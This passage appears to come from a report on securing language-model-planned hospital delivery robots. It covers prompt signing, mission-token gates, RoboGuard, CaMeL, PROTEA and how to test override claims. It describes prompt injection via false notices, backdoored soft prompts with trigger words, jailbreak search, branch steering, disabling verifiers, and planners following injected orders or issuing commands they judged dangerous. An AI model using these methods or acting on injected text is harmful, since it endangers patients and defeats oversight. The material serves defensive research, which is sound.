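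If the operator signs only a template of the system prompt, the signature doesn't cover live data that the software inserts later, such as the LiDAR summary in Dorzhiev's prompt. The software could insert any text there without invalidating the signature.

The robot could sign each completed prompt with its own key. That would prove only that the robot's software assembled the prompt, so a prompt containing a false scan would still get a valid signature. Every robot would also need a private key.

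A simpler design leaves no blanks in the signed prompt and sends the readings separately, with a provenance label. If a blank has to stay, the designer can restrict it to fixed values, such as "clear" or "blocked" for each of eight directions. This keeps hostile sentences out of the blank, but a false reading can still get in.

### An old prompt with a valid signature

A system prompt's signature stays valid after the prompt is replaced. Suppose version 6 of the hospital's prompt let the robots accept changes of destination from signs, and the hospital removed this permission in version 7 after a misdelivery. An intruder who puts version 6 back can reuse its original signature and does not have to forge anything.

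The robot therefore has to check more than the signature. For a prompt with version number *v* and expiry date *e*, it should require

Verify = true, *v* ≥ *v*(min) and today's date ≤ *e*.

Here *v*(min) is the highest version the robot has accepted so far. The robot has to store this number where an intruder can't lower it, and the robot also needs a clock that an intruder can't turn back. If version 7 proves faulty and the hospital wants to return to the old text, it must sign that text as version 8.

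Peh's fences can include a timestamp, but it is optional and his verification steps never check it, so a genuine fence from last year would pass. Rajagopalan and Rao's sequence numbers do stop old requests. If the prompt has an expiry date, a fleet that can't fetch a renewed prompt stops delivering on the day the old one expires. The hospital could renew the prompt weeks early and have the robots warn staff well before that date.

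### Keys on a real robot

All of this assumes that the private key stays secret. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, examined how the Unitree G1 humanoid handles its keys. He found:

- One layer of encryption on the robot's configuration files used the same key on every G1, and his software recovered that key in under 0.02 seconds.
- Any user account on the robot could read, and even overwrite, a private key that identifies the robot to Unitree's servers.
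- A program that connects to a cloud service had certificate checks switched off, so it could not tell the real server from an impostor.
- The robot had no hardware security module, a chip that uses a key without revealing it.

More than 500 attempts to undo another layer of encryption, tied to the individual robot's identity, failed. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a company that specialises in robot security, and so has an interest in finding faults. But he also says the G1's security is probably the most elaborate he has seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that others may be worse. He did not show that the exposed private key would get an attacker into Unitree's servers.

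None of these keys signs a prompt, but managing signing keys the same way would ruin a signing system. If every robot held the same secret, an attacker could buy one, take it apart and forge prompts for all the others. A hospital can avoid this by keeping private keys off its robots, since a robot that only checks prompts doesn't need one. Peh recommends keeping an organisation's main key in protected hardware and replacing everyday signing keys every 30 to 90 days. During each change, the verifier accepts both the old key and the new one, so a stolen key keeps working until the hospital withdraws it.

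An intruder with full control of the robot can get around the signature check without the private key, by replacing the public key with their own or switching off the verifier. If the robot's agent has administrator rights, as in DARKNAVY's Unitree demonstration, an injected sentence could make it disable the check on the system prompt. The verifier should therefore run where the planner has no rights, preferably on a separate computer.

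### What the cloud provider receives and adds

The hospital's verifier checks the prompt before it leaves the building, but some customers reach their model through a relay, a service that forwards messages to the provider and can rewrite them. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes a small program beside the agent and another in front of the model, each signing what it sends to the other. If the relay changes a signed field, the signature no longer verifies.

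The provider can still add its own text alongside the hospital's signed prompt. Guo and Cai note that many models start with a default system prompt even when the customer supplies none. The added text can be there for good reasons, such as safety, but the hospital's signature doesn't cover it. The hospital can't see whether that text conflicts with its own rules, or when the provider changes it.

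*Beyond Training* (2026) found that two of the four providers it examined, Anthropic and Google, sign parts of their models' output, such as a record of the model's reasoning. Google also signs requests to use a tool. These signatures let the provider confirm that its own model produced a passage when the customer sends it back. Outsiders can't verify them, and they don't show which system prompt the model received. To be certain of that, a hospital would have to run the model on its own computers.

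### A model with a backdoor

Running its own model would not help the hospital if someone had already tampered with that model. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), a Binghamton University paper presented at the robotics conference IROS 2026, studies such tampering in robot planners. It assumes a common arrangement in which many robots share one large model on a server and each robot has a small set of trained values that adapts the model to its work. Engineers call these values a soft prompt, but they are numbers that nobody can read as text.

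The attacker in this study plants a backdoor in the soft prompt, either by supplying its training data or by using access to the place where engineers train it. They can't tamper with the robot or the shared model. The planner works normally until a request contains a chosen trigger word, and then it produces a harmful plan.

Across seven fairly small models, with at most eight billion parameters each, the trigger produced the full harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of trials. Without it, the planners behaved normally in 99.4% to 100%. In a household simulator, the backdoored planners completed about as many ordinary tasks as planners without a backdoor, so a hospital's acceptance tests would probably not reveal the backdoor. Popular Science describes a demonstration in which a real robot arm, told to cut an apple, moved a toy knife to a plastic hand instead.

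The signed system prompt would pass every check during such an attack, because nobody has changed it. The hospital could also ask its supplier to sign the soft prompt, so that it could detect any changes made after delivery. But if the attacker had corrupted the training data, the backdoor would already be in the soft prompt when the supplier signed it, and the signature would still be valid.

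## Can the limits on a robot be enforced outside the language model?

A planner with a backdoor can run under an approved system prompt for months and then produce a harmful plan. The plan does no damage if a gate outside the model rejects it, so the designer can let the planner propose anything.

The gate must compare each proposed action with a record of what is allowed. In AuthGuard-R, a design that Chepuri and Srivastava published in September 2026, this record is a mission token, a signed statement of what one robot may do, with which objects, where and until when. One gate accepts only actions that the token permits, and another gate checks physical safety.

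### From a nurse's sentence to a signed mission

A program called the mission compiler turns the nurse's request into a token. It may use a language model to suggest the token's contents, but a conventional program checks the format, and the nurse reviews the token before she signs it. The display highlights permissions that affect privacy or physical safety. The system keeps her original sentence for later reference, but the gate uses only the structured fields.

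For the delivery to Station 101, the token could contain the following.

| Field | Value for this delivery |
|---|---|
| Mission number, format version and nonce | Delivery 4417, version 1, and a random number for this mission alone |
| Robot | Robot 3 |
| Issuer | The nurse who placed the order |
| Task | Her original sentence |
| Actions | Drive, carry, hand over |
| Objects | One numbered medicine package |
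| Regions | Pharmacy Desk A, the public corridor, Nurse Station 101 |
| Limits | A maximum speed |
| State conditions | Drawer locked while the robot is moving |
| Expiry | 14:30 |
| Approval rule | One nurse; a supervisor as well for a restricted area |

Planners output proposals in different formats, such as JSON or Python code. A normaliser converts each proposal into a standard form that gives the action, object, starting point, destination, numerical settings and tool. If a field is missing or ambiguous, the normaliser has to reject the action or request clarification. It must not pick the nearest object or take a destination from a sign.

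The normalised action also carries one of AuthGuard-R's eight provenance labels: operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, retrieved document, memory or model. An operator can change the mission, and a trusted sensor can update the robot's position or report an obstacle. Camera text, ordinary speech, documents, memories and the model's own output can inform the plan but cannot change the mission. These rules apply to each field of the mission separately.

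For a mission *M*, a proposed action *a*, the robot's situation *s* and the time *t*, the authorisation test is

Auth(*M*, *a*, *s*, *t*) = *C*₁ ∧ *C*₂ ∧ … ∧ *C*ₘ,

where ∧ means "and". The checks cover the robot's identity, the mission's status and expiry, the action and tool, the object and places, the numerical limits, the state conditions and the provenance of protected fields. One failed check is enough for a rejection. Any acceptable alternatives, such as either of two corridors, have to be in the token when the nurse signs it.

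The robot acts only if Auth is true and the safety gate accepts the action. Keeping the two gates separate lets staff see whether the robot refused an action because it was dangerous or because nobody had authorised it.

### A false notice and a real closure

Suppose Robot 3 reads the notice about taking packages to Station 103, and the planner proposes driving there. The gate accepts the robot, package, speed and time but not the destination, because Station 103 is not in the token and camera text cannot add it. The gate rejects the action and records the reason. It doesn't use the planner's explanation, so the explanation cannot change the result.

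The robot can then continue towards Station 101 or ask for help. If a nurse finds that the station really has closed, she can sign an updated mission with Station 103 as the destination. The system marks the earlier mission as superseded, and the gate now accepts the trip it had refused, even though the notice and the planner are unchanged.

The old token no longer works on Robot 3, and the new one won't work on any other robot. The nurse still needs a way to check the closure before she signs.

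### 240 attacks on two planners

Chepuri and Srivastava tested the gate with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B as planners. Each trial combined a signed mission with a false observation, such as camera text or an audio transcript. Half the trials used fixed attack templates, with up to three increasingly forceful versions. In the other half, a second copy of the planner's model revised the attack after each response. The table shows how many times in ten trials the planner proposed an action outside its mission.

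| What the attack tried to change | Haiku, fixed | Haiku, adaptive | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal, such as the destination | 0 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| The object | 10 | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| The apparent source of an order | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| The permitted area | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| A numerical limit | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| The permitted tools or sensors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 60 | 11 | 12 | 50 | 36 |

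The planners followed the attack in 109 of the 240 trials, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 actions. The researchers did not count the other 131 trials as successes for AuthGuard-R, since it had nothing to stop. Haiku almost always kept its original goal but accepted a different object in 17 of 20 trials. A hospital that tested this planner only with false destinations could miss the risk that it would deliver the wrong package.

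The 109 rejections differ from a filter's detection rate because a filter has to recognise an attack, while this gate looks up a destination or object in a list. If the list is right and the normaliser has read the action correctly, the gate rejects a wrong station however persuasive the notice was. The trials therefore mainly check that the program works as designed. Harder tests would involve ambiguous object names or a robot that has mistaken its own position.

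Eleven further hand-built attacks included a reused token, a token for another robot and a missing approval. The safety gate alone let all eleven through, while the two gates together blocked them all. Chepuri and Srivastava chose physically safe actions for this test, so it shows that a safety check can miss unauthorised actions, but not how often a commercial safety monitor would. The gates also accepted all seven legitimate actions, but this is a small sample. A system that wrongly rejected 35% of legitimate actions would still accept seven in a row about one time in twenty (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05).

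A mistake in an early run may be the most useful result for a designer. The mission allowed the robot to return to base only if a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but the encoded policy left out that condition, so the gate accepted an unwarranted return. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. A hospital's gate would probably fail in similar ways, because somebody wrote a permission too broadly.

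In these trials, the prototype, about 1,800 lines of Python, checked symbolic descriptions of actions, and no real or simulated robot moved. The researchers leave a full simulator and a working ROS 2 control loop for future work, so the trials don't show how the gate would handle moving people, failed grasps or a plan that changes partway through.

### What a hospital still has to trust

Chepuri and Srivastava also prove several properties of the design. The main theorem limits an attacker's chance of getting an unauthorised action past the gate:

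P(bypass) ≤ P(forged signature) + P(hash collision).

Both terms are negligible for a sound signature method and hash function. The theorem assumes that the gate's policy checker makes no mistakes. Other proofs cover reused tokens, tokens moved between robots and attempts by untrusted sources to change protected fields. These proofs also depend on assumptions; for example, the protection against reuse requires a permanent record of completed missions. If an engineer restored that record from yesterday's backup, a finished delivery could become active again.

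A hospital would have to trust several other parts of the system:

- The mission compiler could put the wrong station in the token, and a hurried nurse could sign it.
- The normaliser could translate two different robot commands into the same standard action.
- The clock could run slow and keep an expired mission active.
- The position estimate could place the robot at Station 101 when it is really at Station 103, and the gate would then approve the handover.
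- A thief with a nurse's signing key could create valid missions.

Most of these parts are ordinary software, which engineers can test exhaustively or review line by line, unlike a language model. Position estimates are harder to verify because they depend on sensors that an attacker may be able to mislead. The robot should therefore confirm its location independently before it opens the drawer, perhaps by checking a fixed electronic tag at the station.

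### RoboGuard and the safety rules

AuthGuard-R needs a separate safety gate. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible one called RoboGuard. A general rule such as "do not harm people" is too vague for an ordinary program to check, so RoboGuard gives its rules and a map of the robot's surroundings to a second language model that never receives the user's messages. This model translates the rules into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, never or eventually.

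If the map shows a hazard in region 2, for instance, the model might write

□ ¬goto(region 2),

which means that the robot must never go there. A conventional program turns the formulas into a state machine, a diagram of permitted and forbidden situations, and runs the proposed plan through it. If the plan fails, the program replaces it with one that satisfies the formulas.

The researchers tested seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit and secretly watching someone. They used ten phrasings of each in three simulated settings, for a total of 210 trials per attack. RoboPAIR, a program that searches for jailbreaks, succeeded in 92.3% of trials against the GPT-4o planner without RoboGuard and in 2.3% with it. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state and adapt to it, the success rate was 5.2%. The planner still completed every safe task with RoboGuard running.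 On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all the RoboPAIR attacks, which had all succeeded without it.

A proof guarantees that the final plan satisfies the formulas, but a language model writes those formulas and can leave something out. For example, it sometimes failed to identify a hammer as a possible weapon. In tests in an office building, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the model reasoned through the rules before writing the formulas, and 12.8% when it didn't. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, since it cannot write a rule about a person who isn't on the map.

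RoboGuard's rules in these tests covered privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas, so a trip to Station 103 would break none of them. A hospital could add a rule about the destination, but that rule would have to change with every delivery and come from someone entitled to set it, as a mission token already does.

### CaMeL and the origin of each value

CaMeL keeps untrusted text out of a program's sequence of steps, and it applies this protection before there is a plan to check. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program. A second model reads untrusted material but cannot use tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a record attached to each value that lists the value's sources and who may read it. An interpreter checks this record before every tool call.

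A delivery robot built this way would have its program of steps before its camera read anything. The words on a notice could become the value of a variable, but they could not add a trip to the program.

The evidence comes from software agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams in which one agent delegates work to others. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. A version that also tracked the origin of data passed between agents reduced the rate to 0.0%, but the agents completed fewer tasks, though the drop was modest for the most capable models.

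Although 0.2% is low, the researchers built an attack that shows how protecting each agent separately can fail. One agent summarised a database that contained a hostile instruction and put the summary into a message to a second agent. The second agent treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed private data to an outsider, even though both agents had applied CaMeL correctly. A robot would have the same weakness if its vision program summarised a notice and sent the summary to the route planner as an instruction. Provenance labels therefore have to stay attached to the data in every transfer between programs.

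CaMeL also has trouble with plans that depend on what the robot finds. A useful delivery plan might have one branch for when a station is open and another for when it is closed. A false closure notice could then send the robot down the second branch without adding any steps to the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer screen, where fake buttons can trigger a harmful but already approved path. A mission token that listed both stations would allow the same diversion. The hospital could prevent it by requiring confirmation of the closure from a trusted source, such as its own list of open stations.

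### PROTEA and a model that reviews plans

Rules and tokens cover only the dangers somebody thought to write down. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a language model to look for others. The system removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room and then checks the plan one step at a time. After each step, another call to the model updates the description. This could reveal, for example, that a robot is about to throw away a box in which it has just put someone's medicine.

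The researchers built a test set from 750 household plans and 91 harmful behaviours. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious plans that the judge flagged. The table compares judging the whole plan at once with PROTEA's step-by-step method.

| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Recall, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
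| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

PROTEA made these three models flag more harmless plans without catching noticeably more malicious ones. Some of the models flagged a robot for approaching a bin before it had thrown anything away. The method helped three other models, which had missed between 21% and 49% of malicious plans when they checked each plan as a whole.

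With Grok-3-mini as PROTEA's judge, 31% of flagged plans were harmless. The proportion would probably be far higher on a ward, where malicious plans are rare. The models were also worst at detecting the loss of important items such as keys and phones, and a misdelivery is more like that kind of loss than like a fire or a poisoning.

Shiqi Zhang, one of PROTEA's developers, told Popular Science that PROTEA was "reasonably accurate". That accuracy may be good enough for warning staff, but not for the only check between a planner and the motors. PROTEA also judges whether a plan is harmful, but has no signed order showing which station the nurse chose.

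### Closing the other routes to the motors

A gate is useless if commands can bypass it, as they can on an unprotected ROS 2 network. SROS2, a set of tools for managing ROS 2's security features, can prevent this. *SROS2* (2022) explains that a program with authentication turned on communicates only with others that also use it. Access rules limit what each authenticated program may do on the network, and encryption prevents outsiders from replaying old messages, according to *Robot Operating System 2* (2022).

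A hospital could configure its network so that only the gate can publish motion commands and the planner can publish only proposals. The gate would then control which commands reach the motors. The network settings would not block the notice, which arrives through a legitimate camera program, or check whether a permitted message contains the right destination.

The robot also has to stay safe if the gate crashes. Chepuri and Srivastava warn against a controller that falls back on the planner's raw commands when the gate stops responding. Ordinary movement should instead stop until the gate is working again.

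### Approvals that outlast their purpose

A gate with an accurate list of permissions can still approve the wrong action if some of those permissions should have expired. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a permission that outlasts the situation it was meant for "residual authority". They studied it in software agents that save a user's approvals to avoid asking again.

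How quickly permissions accumulated depended on the software. In the coding agent Goose, approvals from a single task removed the approval step from every later action in the test that would otherwise have needed one. In Gemini CLI, the step was removed from 12% of such actions after one task and 84% after 64. In Codex, the figure was 12% after 64 tasks.

The researchers then ran 508 prompt injection attacks on agents that had saved approvals from 64 earlier, harmless tasks. Without saved approvals, no attack succeeded, because each harmful action needed new consent. The table shows success rates for the four models on which saved approvals made a clear difference. Success rates for the other two models, from the Llama and Claude families, stayed near zero.

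| A saved approval applies to | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of the same tool | 27.9% | 35.1% | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| The same tool within a limited scope | 8.8% | 11.6% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Exactly the same resource | 2.9% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| The current task only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As approvals accumulated, the agents' software stopped prompting for consent, but the models did not generally attempt more harmful actions. Narrower approvals reduced the effect, and only approvals tied to one task removed it.

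A hospital robot could acquire residual authority from a one-time approval. Suppose a nurse approves Station 103 on Monday because Station 101 is being repainted. If the robot saves that approval, a false notice on Thursday can send it back to Station 103 without anyone's consent. Recording the exact station in the approval wouldn't prevent this, because the false notice sends the robot to the same station. The approval has to expire when Monday's delivery ends.

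AuthGuard-R gives each mission an expiry time and closes it on completion. A supervisor's approval should cover only one version of the mission and one kind of action. If every action became unauthorised at the 14:30 deadline, a robot in a lift with the medicine still in its drawer would be stuck there. The token could instead let the robot return to the pharmacy after the deadline but not hand over the medicine.

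### The cost of precise orders

People often leave out details that a mission token needs. "Bring the package to the office" doesn't identify the package or the office, and "Inspect the room" doesn't specify whether the robot may record video. The compiler has to get the missing details from the user, which takes time that the language interface was supposed to save. Requests such as "Find out what the patient needs" are harder still, because nobody can list the objects and destinations in advance. A nurse may have to approve the job in stages.

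If a hospital makes 200 robot deliveries a day and staff spend 15 seconds checking each token, the checks take 50 minutes of staff time. If ten deliveries also need a new destination and each waits four minutes for approval, the robots spend 40 minutes waiting. These totals may be acceptable, but a single delay could hold up an urgent dose at night, when the only nurse on the ward is with another patient. Chepuri and Srivastava expect that waiting for a supervisor could take longer than any of the cryptographic checks.

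Staff might respond by listing every station in every token. The robot would then never need a new signature when a station closes, but a false notice could send any package to any station. Constantly asking people to confirm destinations has a similar risk, because someone who approves 50 correct destinations in a row may not read the next one. A better compromise might be to name one backup station in each order and let the robot use it only if the hospital's own records show that the main station has closed.

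A gate can also delay a delivery. If the notice makes the planner propose Station 103 again after every rejection, the robot stays where it is. After two or three rejections, the software could remove the notice from the prompt and ask for a plan based only on the signed mission and trusted sensors.

### Who may tell the robot to stop?

A stop command that anyone can use also lets a prankster, or an attacker with a hidden loudspeaker, delay medicine deliveries. But if only the operator can stop the robot, a patient whose drip line has caught on it has to wait for the operator to stop it.

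Anyone can press the emergency stop button on an industrial machine without proving who they are, but not everyone can restart the machine. The button cuts power to the motors, sometimes after braking, through a dedicated safety circuit that does not rely on the main computer. It stays engaged until someone resets it, and restarting the machine then takes a separate command, which a hospital could reserve for logged-in staff. A malicious person can still press the button, but has to stand next to the robot and can stop only one at a time.

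A safety-rated controller protects people who can't reach the button. It is a dedicated computer with a fixed, thoroughly tested program, often with two channels that check each other. It uses laser scanners or pressure-sensitive bumpers to detect when someone is close. It can slow the robot when a person enters an outer zone and stop it when they enter an inner one. It also stops the robot if a sensor fails or the two channels give different results. A bystander doesn't have to say anything to be protected, and no sign or voice can change the controller's limits, because it doesn't process language.

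Speed is another reason to keep the planner out of this decision. A robot travelling at speed *v* that takes time *t* to react and brakes at rate *b* covers a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

before it stops. At 1 metre per second, with braking at 1 metre per second squared, a controller that reacts in 0.1 seconds stops the robot within 0.6 metres. The GPT-4o planner that searched for a red can took 4.7 seconds per reply. At that speed, the robot would travel 5.2 metres.

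For an action *a*, the whole arrangement can be written as

Move(*a*) = Auth(*a*) ∧ Safe(*a*) ∧ ¬(*B* ∨ *D* ∨ *V* ∨ *O*),

where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". *B* stands for the button, *D* for a person detected too close, *V* for a spoken stop and *O* for a stop from the operator. Movement requires both gates to accept and every stop signal to be off, while any one signal is enough to stop the robot. The authorisation gate therefore has no power to veto a stop.

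Spoken stops are still useful because scanners have blind spots. Many scan a flat plane near the floor and could miss the drip line. A simple detector for the word "stop", separate from the planner, could trigger the brief pause suggested earlier for the hospital robot. A loudspeaker could trigger repeated pauses, but the robot shouldn't start ignoring voices after a few false alarms, because the next "stop" might come from the patient. Someone would have to find the loudspeaker. The hospital can't entirely prevent such delays, since anyone can hold up the robot by standing in front of it.

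Stopping is not always enough. A gripper that has closed on someone's hand has to open, and a robot that halts in a fire door may have to move. AuthGuard-R allows for a small set of emergency actions with their own conditions, such as releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe place or asking for help. Members of the public should not be able to trigger all of these by voice. A false emergency that sends the robot back to base is worse than one that causes a brief pause, because it takes the medicine away from the ward instead of just delaying it.

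Even an emergency stop button can be dangerous on a humanoid, because a robot that needs power to balance can fall on someone when the power goes off. Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds, according to Popular Science. The German company Neura Robotics is reportedly designing robots to collapse on themselves if their joints break and they can't stay upright. A humanoid may need working motors and balance software to stop safely, which makes it harder to keep the stop function independent of the robot's main computer.

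## How should a claim that a robot cannot be overridden be tested?

A maker that has signed its robot's system prompt, trained the planner and put a gate in front of the motors may want to advertise that the robot's limits cannot be overridden. How to test this claim depends on what it means. If it means that nobody can alter the stored prompt unnoticed, an engineer can change one character and see whether the verifier rejects the prompt. If it means that no input can make the model break its rules, testing is harder, because it takes many trials with hostile input and a statistical estimate. If it means that the robot will never act outside its mission, someone has to watch where the robot goes.

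### Conditions to fix before the first trial

A tester who sets the rules after seeing the results can make almost any robot look safe. Leong's deletion rate for the same trials ranged from 1.2% to 20.2%, depending on which calls counted as a success. Before testing the delivery to Station 101, a tester could write down these conditions.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Channels | Typed requests, speech, signs, stored memory and messages from other robots |
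| Attacker's knowledge | The model, the system prompt and the gate's rules, but no staff login or signing key |
| Attempts | Twenty testers with 50 attempts each on every channel |
| Successful attack | The robot leaves its permitted area, carries the wrong package, opens its drawer anywhere except Station 101, or misses the 14:30 deadline |
| Unclear outcomes | Timeouts appear as a separate figure |
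| Version | One model, prompt and gate throughout, with a new test after any change |

The test should define success by the robot's movements, because the model's text can be misleading. A model may agree to a harmful order but write a plan that the robot can't execute. Huang and colleagues found that this was common with older chatbot attacks. A model may also identify a danger in its written reasoning and still issue the command, as GPT-4o did in the tests with a real vehicle.

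*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) scored the plans and outcomes of nine planning systems, all using GPT-4, in a simulated home. A program checked the state of the objects after each plan had run, and GPT-4 also read each plan and judged whether it would work. On detailed hazardous tasks, PCA-EVAL caused the hazard 36% of the time according to the program's check, but GPT-4 judged that its plans would work 17% of the time. For ProgPrompt, the figures were 51% and 68%.

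Both methods can be wrong. GPT-4's judgements matched people's about nine times in ten. The simulator could not represent a wet surface, and errors in its physics sometimes made a sound plan fail. With a real robot, a tester can record the robot's position and whether the drawer opened.

The tester should also record whether the planner followed the attack and whether the gate rejected the action. Otherwise, a maker could credit its gate with stopping attacks that the planner had refused, and changing the planner later would expose the mistake.

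### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A fixed list of known attacks usually flatters a defence. The designers may have written their rules or trained their model with the same list. The result is also an average over the list, whereas a real attacker repeats whatever works. If attack *i* on a list of *k* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, the test reports

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ) / *k*,

but an attacker who has tried them all can achieve the largest *p*ᵢ.

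The best attack can succeed far more often than the average one. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested four attack methods on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, a Google model for robots. The model received a picture and an instruction and had to answer "okay" or "deny". On one set of 90 pictures, with RoboGuard as the defence, the attacks succeeded 94%, 31%, 8% and 7% of the time. The benchmark's security rate is 100% minus the average of these figures, or 65%. A hospital that relied on that rate would badly underestimate the risk from an attacker who knew the best method, which rewords a harmful request so that the harm is less obvious.

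RoboGuard stopped nearly all RoboPAIR attacks in its developers' own tests. In tests by Yeke and colleagues, it cut RoboPAIR's success rate only from 81% to 31% and had no effect on the reworded requests. They found that words such as "violently" sometimes disappeared when RoboGuard translated an instruction into robot commands. However, they had to approximate the rules and map that RoboGuard needs, and they scored answers about still pictures instead of plans. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how RoboGuard would perform on a robot it was set up for, but they show how much a defence's score can depend on the test.

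An adaptive attacker studies the defended robot and revises the attack after each failure. This is a fairer test than a fixed set of attacks because the maker has to commit to a design first. The robot may then work in corridors for years while attackers buy the same model and practise on it. Nasr and colleagues showed that filters with near-perfect results on fixed attacks can do badly against adaptive ones.

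A maker could object that a visitor with a marker pen doesn't know the system prompt or the gate's rules. The tester can address this by reporting separate results for a passer-by, someone who owns the same robot and an insider who has read the prompt. The claim that nobody can override the robot has to hold for the insider too.

An adaptive attack is not necessarily strong. In Chepuri and Srivastava's trials, Qwen followed the adaptive attacks less often than the fixed ones. A maker could therefore pass an "adaptive" test by using a poor attacker. To prevent this, the tester can start from the best known fixed attacks and use skilled people as well as programs. The tester can also run every attack with the defence switched off first, because if an attack fails even then, its failure against the defended robot is little evidence that the defence works.

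The attacker also has to adapt to the defence under test. Yeke and colleagues appear to have generated their RoboPAIR prompts once and stored them for later use. If so, an attacker who adapted to RoboGuard would probably achieve a higher success rate than the 31% reported.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that 300 independent attacks all fail. The robot's true failure rate could be zero, or it could be low enough for the tester to have missed it by luck. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which a clean record in *n* trials would still occur one time in twenty:

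(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works well for more than about 30 trials. The last column below shows the chance of at least one successful attack in 100 independent encounters if the true rate equals the bound.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | At least one success in 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
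| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Zero successes in 300 attempts, like the result Peh reported for fenced prompts, is thus compatible with a robot that would probably fail within 100 encounters. The same formula applies to false positives, such as those in the firewall test with 20 harmless commands. Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs per attack, which is enough to distinguish 61% from 100% but not to support a claim that an attack never works. At one minute per trial, 30,000 trials would take three weeks of continuous running on one robot, so most would have to be simulated.

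The trials also have to be independent, and repeats of one sentence usually aren't. If the tester repeats each attack text *m* times and the correlation between repeats is *ρ*, the effective number of trials is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

If ten texts are each tried 30 times and results for the same text have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials give only as much information as about 19 independent ones, and the upper bound on the override rate rises from 1% to about 14%. If each text either always works or never does, the 300 trials are equivalent to only ten.

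Dorzhiev's firewall trials show the effect, since two of the 19 texts produced all 58 successes in 570 trials. Treating the trials as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 13% for the success rate. Counting texts instead gives 1% to 33%. Even the wider interval assumes the 19 texts are a random sample of what attackers would write, but Dorzhiev chose them to cover particular categories.

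No formula corrects for a kind of attack that the tester never tried. If all 300 trials used printed signs, the 1% bound doesn't apply to speech or to a style of sign that somebody invents next year. An adaptive attacker makes the sample more relevant but can't make it complete, so a maker should state the bound with the channels and attack methods it covers.

The bound doesn't suit a deterministic gate either. The formula would give an upper bound of 2.7% for AuthGuard-R, which rejected all 109 unauthorised actions in its live trials, but the gate doesn't reject each action with some probability. It returns the same result for the same action every time, even when that result is wrong, as it was when the low-battery condition was missing. Engineers can learn more by changing each field of a valid action in turn, trying every station on the map, and reviewing the code that compares the action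 with the token. They still need trials with ordinary language to find sentences that the mission compiler or normaliser misreads.

### A genuine counterpart for every attack

A robot that never leaves its charging station would pass a test that measured only whether it could be diverted. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore propose pairing each signed mission with physically safe actions that differ from it in one respect, such as the destination. They also propose reporting physical safety, authorisation and useful work separately.

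A hospital could extend the pairs to the other things a delivery robot has to get right.

| Measure | Hostile or false case | Genuine counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked and tasks completed | A notice diverts packages to Station 103, and the robot does not deliver there | With ordinary notices on the walls, the package reaches Station 101 by 14:30 |
| Changes of order | A stranger claims to be the supervisor, and the destination stays the same | A nurse signs a change to Station 103, and the robot goes there |
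| Warnings | A loudspeaker reports a spill that does not exist, and the robot checks and continues | There is a spill, and the robot avoids it |
| Recovery after refusal | The gate rejects a diversion, and the robot resumes its original delivery | The gate rejects a valid action by mistake, and staff can get the robot moving again |

The false and true warnings in the test should be as similar as possible. If every false warning came from a loudspeaker and every true one from a nurse, a robot that ignored loudspeakers would get a perfect score, but it would also ignore a real fire announcement made over one.

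Some researchers combine the results in one score. For a security rate *S* and a utility rate *U* (the share of legitimate requests accepted or completed), RoboJailBench reports the harmonic mean

2*SU* / (*S* + *U*).

A robot that refuses everything scores zero because *U* is zero. But a robot that blocks every attack and completes 80% of its tasks scores 89%, the same as one that blocks 89% of attacks and completes 89% of its tasks. The first would frustrate the nurses by failing one task in five, while the second would let one attack in nine succeed, so a hospital needs to see both rates.

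RoboJailBench pairs each of its 590 pictures with a harmful and a benign instruction. Without an attack, the five models tested rejected 88% to 98% of the harmful instructions and accepted 95% to 99% of the benign ones. RoboGuard improved the models' average security rate under attack on all six picture sets, and a defensive prompt from Google researchers improved it on five.

RoboGuard also accepted every benign instruction, although the undefended Gemini model accepted only 89% to 98%, depending on the set. A guard that can only reject requests shouldn't increase the number accepted. The defended set-up may have presented or marked the requests differently, so the comparison of utility with and without RoboGuard is hard to trust.

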